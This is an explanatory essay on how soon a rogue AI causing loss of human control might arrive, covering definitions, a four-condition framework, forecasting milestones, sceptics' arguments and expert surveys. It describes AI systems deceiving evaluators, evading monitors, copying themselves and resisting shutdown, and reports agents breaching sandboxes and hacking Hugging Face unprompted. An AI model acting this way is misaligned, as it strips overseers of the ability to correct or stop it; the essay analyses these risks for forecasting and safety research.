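# How soon rogue AI could arrive, and why no trend line can date it

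## What is the rogue-AI scenario, and what would a forecast of it have to date?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and resists their attempts to stop it. If it succeeds, the result is loss of control, meaning people can no longer stop, correct or contain the system. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced versions of it. It has become pressing because many researchers now expect very capable AI soon. According to *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), expert estimates of the time until AI matches and then surpasses people fell over roughly ten years from decades or centuries to single-digit years.

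Those estimates concern how capable AI will be. A forecast of rogue AI also has to cover whether a capable AI will turn against the people in charge of it and succeed.

### What counts as rogue, and what counts as lost

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a May 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large part of humanity. His argument that such a system is possible starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would generally outperform people, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learn and read far faster than any human. If both hold, someone could build a superintelligence (an AI much better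 than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) that sets its own subgoals and acts on them. It would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

Bengio argued that people *could* build a rogue AI, which is weaker than saying that they will. The only timing in his argument is that this becomes possible once someone knows the principles for building superintelligence. He described several ways it might happen. A malicious person might build one on purpose. A company or an army seeking an advantage might build one by accident, by giving an AI a goal that it pursues in harmful ways nobody intended. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to cut the human population. "Rogue" is an awkward word for the malicious person's AI, since it would be doing what its maker wanted, but everyone else would still have lost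 control of it.

Bengio's 2023 definition is based on harm, but most later definitions concern control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel that Bengio chairs, loss of control means that nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares that older wording with the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model and does not require the loss to last.

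The choice of definition changes the question a forecaster has to answer. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement among them. A bill before the US Senate defines it to include an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, happened long ago. Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which gives three degrees: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and which people can end only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and means human extinction. A forecaster could sensibly give those three very different dates. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026)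 mainly distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", and adds that even an irreversible loss might leave people permanently marginalised rather than extinct.

The rogue-AI scenario is a form of loss of control in which AI systems actively undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. The definition of loss of control in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people passively cede control, for instance by relying on AI for more and more decisions.

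### Four conditions

For a rogue AI to bring about loss of control, four things have to be true together:

1. Some AI system is capable enough to defeat human control.
2. That system is disposed to act against its overseers.
3. It has the opportunity, through the access and permissions it holds.
4. The people responsible fail to stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names capability, propensity and deployment environment as the factors, and discusses oversight alongside them. Oversight should be listed separately, since some experts find the scenario implausible because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

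A rogue AI would need some combination of capabilities, such as planning and acting over long periods, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, disabling or evading monitors, and copying itself to new machines. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or how strong each capability would have to be. As of August 2026, the evidence in the Singapore Consensus concerned individual capabilities and did not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

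An AI with all those abilities might still do as people ask. The usual reason to fear that it won't is misalignment, a conflict between the system's goals and what its developers, its users or society intended. This can happen without anyone being careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, even though that goal fitted its training perfectly. In another experiment in the report, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. A person could also instruct a system to undermine control.

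Opportunity depends on where people deploy the system. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to cause harm. An agent that can rent cloud computers, run code and move money has many more, and one connected to a power grid could do more damage still. Companies and governments make these deployment decisions, often under competitive pressure, and can change them within weeks.

If a system copies itself to an outside server and engineers delete it the same afternoon, it has gone rogue by any ordinary use of the word. But because the engineers stopped it, nobody has lost control in the sense used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

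The conditions are linked. A more capable AI is better at hiding a bad disposition and harder to shut down, and people will give it more access because it is more useful. The conditions could still be met at different times. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems already have, or could get, the capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing, which might be misalignment or a malfunction. They think it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat, but they don't say when it would. On their account, the world could stay in that state for a long time or hardly any time.

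### What forecasters date instead

Almost all published timelines date only capability, and they use a stand-in milestone that is easier to define than "capable enough to defeat human control".

The most common stand-in is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is also the most loosely defined. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Aguirre requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, at or above the level of top humans. The term is so loose that well-informed people have disagreed about whether AGI already exists. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, was basically AGI. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because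 the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has more or less given up on the term and uses a ladder of narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives each one a test:

- Automated Coder (AC). This is the point, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In the model, AIs using 5% of the company's computing power must get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI.
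- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, in the version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The model's test is about "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The AI must match a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher.
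- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
- Superintelligence, or ASI. The gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

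Definitions vary even for superintelligence, the highest level of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which sounds like a higher bar than beating the best individual.

None of these milestones requires that humans lose control of an AI. A perfectly obedient AI could pass every test on the list, in which case the date of TED-AI would mark a major change in the labour market but not a loss of control. A system that was superb at hacking and concealment but mediocre at much else might also escape control before it qualified as AGI. Stix and colleagues point out that some definitions of loss of control presuppose superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

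### How to read a timeline

A timeline is usually a spread of probability over years, and forecasters tend to report three dates from it. They give the event a 10% chance of happening by the 10th-percentile date, a 50% chance by the median and a 90% chance by the 90th percentile.

A hypothetical forecaster writing at the end of 2026 gives 2035 as her median date for TED-AI. She puts a 10% chance on the next two years, so her 10th percentile is the end of 2028. She reaches 75% by the end of 2046 but 90% only in 2080, because she thinks progress might stall for a generation. She might give 2035 itself only about 5%, so a newspaper would mislead its readers by reporting that she expects expert-level AI that year. She can also tell a government to be ready by 2028 without contradicting her median. She would be surprised if TED-AI arrived in 2028, but if she is good at forecasting, the events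 she gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

The most likely single year can also differ from the median. The scenario *AI 2027* set its takeoff in 2027 because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered that the most likely year. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. Other members of the team had even later medians.

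Most timelines also have a long tail of late dates, which comparing medians alone misses. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each published a forecast for AC, using a shared model with their own settings. All three thought AC might arrive very soon, and their 10th percentiles fell within five months of one another, but their 90th percentiles were forty years apart. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use for decisions.

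It helps to know whether a number is a model's output or the forecaster's overall judgment. When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, Eli Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's median for AC in his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

The August 2026 forecasts are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November 2026 update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose the invented forecaster's 50% by 2035 also assumes no such slowdown. She thinks there is a 40% chance that governments or companies will slow development, and in that case she would give only 20% by 2035. Her unconditional probability is 0.6 × 50% plus 0.4 × 20%, or 38%, so her unconditional median is some years after 2035.

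Getting from her timeline to a forecast of rogue AI takes three more numbers, each conditional on the ones before:

P(rogue AI) = P(capable) × P(disposed, if capable) × P(opportunity, if both) × P(not stopped, if all three)

If we leave the slowdown aside and treat TED-AI as the level that matters, her probability for the twenty years to the end of 2046 is 75%. If she puts the other three probabilities at 40%, 50% and 30%, the product of all four is 4.5%. A colleague with the same timeline who puts them at 80%, 90% and 60% gets about 32%, so their probabilities for the outcome people fear differ sevenfold even though they agree on every date.

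### Three claims about the timing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position on timing in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard smarter-than-human AI as lethally dangerous, so they expect catastrophe very soon after AI becomes capable enough to cause it. Their position suggests three claims, which also make sense for people who consider the other conditions much less likely.

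No trend line shows when rogue AI could arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the problem to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 could warn the United States about nuclear weapons but could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years.

Another claim is that nobody can rule out rogue AI within twenty years, or by the end of 2046. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that not knowing when the technology will come is different from knowing that it is far off, but they don't name a period.

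The remaining claim is that much of the timing depends on surprise breakthroughs, so the next big step might come tomorrow or take ten years.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. Even if progress were smooth and free of surprises, a trend line would give no date if nobody knew how far along it the danger lies. Or the date might be unknowable, but an argument about what machines can do, or about how well people can contain them, could still show that rogue AI won't arrive by 2046.

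## Why have some researchers put it centuries away, or ruled it out?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both problems might become pressing one day, but an evil AI was "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", and he had no idea how to work productively on something that far off. He repeated the comparison at a conference the following March, according to Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

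Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire in 2016 that AI turning evil was "improbable and hundreds of years in the future". He thought an asteroid was more likely to end life on Earth. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a professional association for AI researchers ran an anonymous one-question survey for him that year, asking 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

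It is striking that a quarter of respondents said "never." The 54 who chose the category beginning in 2041 are harder to interpret, because it had no end date. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 3000. Stuart Russell, who was already warning about AI, was among the 54. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe complained that Etzioni had asked only about timing and then drawn a conclusion about danger. In an earlier survey of highly cited researchers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, more than half also gave distant dates, yet more than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

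Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, was less extreme than Ng. In his 2018 book *2062* (in a passage reprinted by Scroll.in), he expected computers to take at least half a century to match people, and perhaps a century or more. In Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave 2200 as the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

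### What the sceptics say in 2026

Ng is still dismissive, but he now gives different reasons. In September 2026 he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. By then OpenAI's agents had hacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face without anyone telling them to attack it. Ng answered in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) that the incident raised engineering problems, which people would solve as they had in aviation. Nobody controls aeroplanes perfectly, but engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

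Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says much the same. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold the agents, were leaky and badly designed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that a person at OpenAI had launched the agents and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped them. He wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people can still switch AI off if they want to. Etzioni told GeekWire (2026) that AI agents are "still tools".

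These arguments are about whether AI systems will turn on people and whether people will stop them. They could be right even if AGI arrived next year, so they don't support a long timeline. They aren't entirely reassuring about safety either. LeCun also thinks that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity, which is a reason to expect more sandboxes to fail. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, which works only if people can still fix the next aeroplane after each accident.

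When the sceptics do talk about dates, they mostly reject very short ones. LeCun said in February 2026 that AGI was still years away (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). In June he ruled out "a country of geniuses in a data center next year" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, doubted Musk's forecast that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect AGI by 2035. Neither LeCun nor Marcus mentions centuries in these remarks, and nobody of similar prominence seems to be defending that figure now, although Ng and Etzioni did not retract it in their 2026 interviews.

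### Missing breakthroughs

Walsh's half-century estimate rested on the claim that AI still needed several breakthroughs. Ng had made the same point in 2015, using machine translation as his example. Translation systems had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did. He inferred that people learn very differently from these systems and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms".

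Walsh may have been right about the algorithms, but a date doesn't follow from that. If AI needs five more breakthroughs, one after another, and each takes ten years, it is fifty years away, but if it needs two and each takes five, it is ten years away. Walsh said that breakthroughs are very hard to predict. That is as good a reason to allow for fifteen years as for a century or more, yet he treated fifty years as a minimum.

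Etzioni gave a different reason for a long timeline. In Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he said that human-level AI wouldn't arrive even in 20 years "because our rate of progress is slow". This extrapolates a slow trend, and it fails if the rate changes, just as extrapolating a fast one does.

The rate did change, at least in mathematics. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas of it. Eight months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract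 fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Some breakthroughs would then still be missing, but it's hard to maintain that AI can't help find them.

### Limits of the current method

LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, will not lead to human-level AI because they learn mainly from text. He estimates that all the text on the public internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. He favors "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensor data and use that to predict the results of an action.

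Even if all this is correct, it rules out only one method, so the date remains open. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models, and his company has raised $1.03 billion to do it. He hopes they will go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If he succeeds soon, the timeline will be short even if he is right about the method he rejects.

Later events have also weakened part of the argument. In February 2026 LeCun said that agents can't exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that language models can't do this. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. He could reply that they predicted consequences poorly, or only inside computers, but an agent can cause trouble with little more than that.

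After the Riemann proof, he turned to what AI still can't do. He wrote that there was no fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot could come close to what an 8-year-old can do without being taught. Some of the replies in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) objected that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The gap in physical skill is still real. Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no deployed humanoid robot is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. This gap matters a great deal for plumbing and care work but much less for rogue AI, since hacking, deceiving people and copying oneself to new machines all happen on computers.

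Marcus puts more weight on reliability. Models still make things up, and in September 2026 he reckoned that AI had met approximately none of the ten challenges he set in 2024. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue that high scores on individual tests don't amount to general intelligence, which means coping flexibly with unfamiliar situations. That is a good objection to the claim that AGI is already here, but it doesn't show how far off AGI is. An unreliable agent could also still be dangerous if it can try a thousand times, because it may need to succeed only once.

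Marcus also argues, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), that the "scaling laws" linking more data and computing power to better models are only empirical observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and have already begun to fade. He's right that they aren't laws of nature, whether or not they are fading. But a pattern that can stop without warning can also speed up, so his point counts against confident predictions of a late arrival as well as an early one.

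### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies take longer to turn them into dependable products, and everyone else takes longer still to reorganise their work around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. So they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout.

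Ng said in January 2026 that for many jobs AI could do only 30 to 40% of the work "now and for the foreseeable future", according to Storyboard18's *Davos 2026* (2026). Scott Alexander, who expects much faster progress, defines the "diffusion gap" in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He also keeps some probability on dates after 2045, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor's team takes such dates seriously.

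Slow adoption is probably the best reason to expect AI's economic effects to take a long time, but it is a weak reason to expect the same of rogue AI. A company can run its most capable system internally months before any hospital or bank approves it, and a system can escape without being widely deployed. Slow adoption would limit how many power grids and payment systems an escaped AI could reach through official access, but not how many it could hack.

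### Doubts that intelligence is a single scale

Some sceptics reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will rise past people. Walsh points out that people vary in many kinds of intelligence, so there is no single human level for a machine to pass. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, argues that every known intelligence is specialised for its own body and surroundings, so a human brain would probably do badly in an octopus's body. He adds that if intelligence alone brought power over the world, people with very high IQs would have far more power than they do.

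The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might come close to human intelligence. He disputes the "singularity hypothesis", on which AI systems that improve themselves rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept up Moore's law only by adding enough people and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. He also argues that bottlenecks limit improvement. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program but not the rest, the whole program runs at most ten times faster. Accelerating growth also tends to flatten out. A well-known model from 1960 projected that world population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

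These are serious objections to the idea that intelligence could rise without limit, but a rogue AI wouldn't need unlimited intelligence. Lopsided abilities might be enough for it to escape control. Chollet's point about high-IQ people is also weaker for software because a program, unlike a gifted person, can be copied a million times, and the copies can work together around the clock. Thorstad's arithmetic doesn't push the danger far into the future either. His example of growth too slow for an explosion is an intelligence that doubles every two years, which would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He doubts that such growth could last, but even a small part of it might be more than the people in charge could control.

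### Multiplying the steps

Most of these positions come without a calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, provide one. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They entered their estimate in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest's definition was demanding. The AI had to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already deployed at scale. They listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

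| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AIs learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
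| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, even though most of these steps look more likely than not, because each added step lowers the total. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten at 80% give about 11% and ten at 90% give about 35%. An estimate that is slightly too low at every step will therefore be far too low overall.

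Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know this, and say that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to produce low odds. They also raise the main objection, that the steps aren't independent. If someone has invented cheap AGI, investors will invest heavily in chips, power stations and robots, so success at one step makes the next more likely. Multiplying is still valid if each probability takes the earlier successes fully into account, but it's easy to estimate each one for today's world instead. If ten steps each look 60% likely today, but success at the first would raise each of the others to 90%, the total is 23%, not the 0.6% that comes from multiplying today's numbers.

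They reply that they did adjust for this. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world and would have much cheaper chips. They also assumed it would face more regulation, more risk of war and more engineered pandemics, so some of the links lower the total. The reply is sound in principle, but it's less clear that they adjusted enough. They put the chance of building enough chips and power at 46% even in a world that already has AGI working for less than $25 an hour, where the profits from building more would be enormous.

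Some of the figures have become outdated since 2023. The 40% for fast learning reflected a worry that many skills take people years of practice with feedback, one attempt after another. In mathematics and coding, developers have got round this by having models practise on huge numbers of problems in parallel. The 16% for running costs started from a very rough estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 managed about 10¹⁵, so matching one human would have taken 100,000 chips or more. Companies now serve models that write professional software to millions of people at once, which they couldn't do if each copy needed anywhere near that many chips. The estimate for robots still looks reasonable, or even generous. So does the 30% risk from regulation, now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development.

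More importantly, the calculation addresses a different question from the one about rogue AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that a superintelligence could make a single devastating attack without being cheap or versatile, but they set that case aside. Removing the steps for running costs, robots and mass production, while keeping their other figures, raises the product from 0.4% to 9%. Also raising the two steps about algorithms and learning to 90% each brings it to about 31%. That would be the chance of a sufficiently capable AI by 2043, without accounting for whether it would turn on people or whether they could stop it.

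### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio also used to expect a long wait. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That month he changed his forecast to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

Hinton gave two main reasons. The first was that the big language models of the time had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, but knew far more than any one person. He took this as a sign that their learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. The second, which Bengio also gave, was that copies of a digital model can pool what they learn. In 2015, Ng had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how well machines learn by comparing amounts of text instead of connections. Machines needed so much more text than people that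 he concluded they learned badly.

Bengio wrote in the summer of 2023 that his estimate had moved from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He changed his mind mostly because ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 had mastered language much sooner than he expected. At first he looked for their flaws, and only later did he ask himself how little might still be missing.

The surprise of two people who knew the technology so well counts against the long forecasts they had held. It is weaker evidence for the new range of 5 to 20 years, because LeCun had the same expertise, watched the same systems appear and didn't change his forecast as they did. Counted from 2023, that range runs from 2028 to 2043. Hinton now sounds more urgent. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he warned in late 2026 that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, though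 that is a deadline for legislators and not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

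## How well have forecasts of AI done?

Hinton and Bengio's 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years is close to the most common prediction of the previous six decades. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for an AI with roughly human abilities.

The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a predictor gave 50% odds. If someone predicted only a partial AI, or only a superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. He used his judgement to date phrases like "during this century". He also sorted the predictors into experts, such as AI researchers and software developers, and non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs.

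Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions, a slightly larger share. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. The experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, which is evidence against the rival theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives so that it can save them from dying.

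Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had added nothing. They could show only that experts' and non-experts' predictions looked alike, because nobody had built human-level AI and most of the predicted dates still lay ahead. But they argue convincingly that people get good at predicting things when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicted in 1995 that AI would arrive in 2015 had to wait twenty years to find out.

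Predicting that AI is about twenty years away is a bad method, though the prediction will probably be right eventually. Anyone who gave that popular answer in 2012 was predicting a date between 2028 and 2037, which many forecasters would now call reasonable.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A database of published predictions overrepresents people who like making predictions. A survey avoids some of this bias by putting the same question to everyone in a field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll of experts in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

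The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The dates below are when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | AI can do all tasks | AI can do all occupations |
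|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the researchers contacted in 2016 replied. The rate had fallen to 10% by the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In that round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and dropped the people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds names through conferences where those companies now publish less. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the newest survey of this kind, came out in September 2026 but records what researchers thought 21 months earlier.

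The forecast date for AI to do all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer in a single year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. It's hard to see what most researchers could have learned that year to justify exactly this change. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also compared the answers on 32 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On average, the dates for those tasks came only one year closer, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

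Some of the narrower forecasts have already failed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that researchers in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by around 2027, but it could arguably do so in 2023.

### Two wordings, decades apart

The last two columns of the table ought to be almost the same. For the tasks column, AI Impacts asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For the occupations column, it asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases it told respondents to consider only whether this would be feasible, not whether anybody would adopt it.

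A job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. But in 2023 it was 69 years later, and in the latest survey it was still 56 years later. Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain the gap.

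Grace and colleagues say they don't know what does. They point out that only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have imagined businesses actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction. The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case just before choosing a date probably pushes the date back. (The most common type of job they named was "computer and mathematical", an odd choice in hindsight.)

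Grace and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect within the tasks question. They asked half the respondents for the chance that AI would reach the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, in about 2057, and the second group's put it 17 years away, in about 2040. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

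The simplest explanation is that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot from whatever the question made them think of. Surveying more people doesn't fix this. With 2,778 respondents, chance variation in the average is already small, but a change of wording can still move the answer by half a century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends against quoting a single median year. It instead combines both wordings of the 2023 survey into a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

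The changes between surveys deserve more trust than the dates, since AI Impacts kept asking both questions. From 2022 to 2024, the forecast date moved 18 years earlier for tasks and 66 years earlier for occupations. Researchers clearly came to expect AI sooner, though it is unclear when they expected it.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys. The panel started with 339 experts (including computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry), 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

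In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, uses a fairly strict definition. A commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as a person would cost. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened at all.

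The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. The same arithmetic gives about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2046. These figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The question also builds in some delay, because a majority of the panel has to notice AGI and agree about it. Slow adoption and the question's conditions on price and commercial availability have little bearing on rogue AI.

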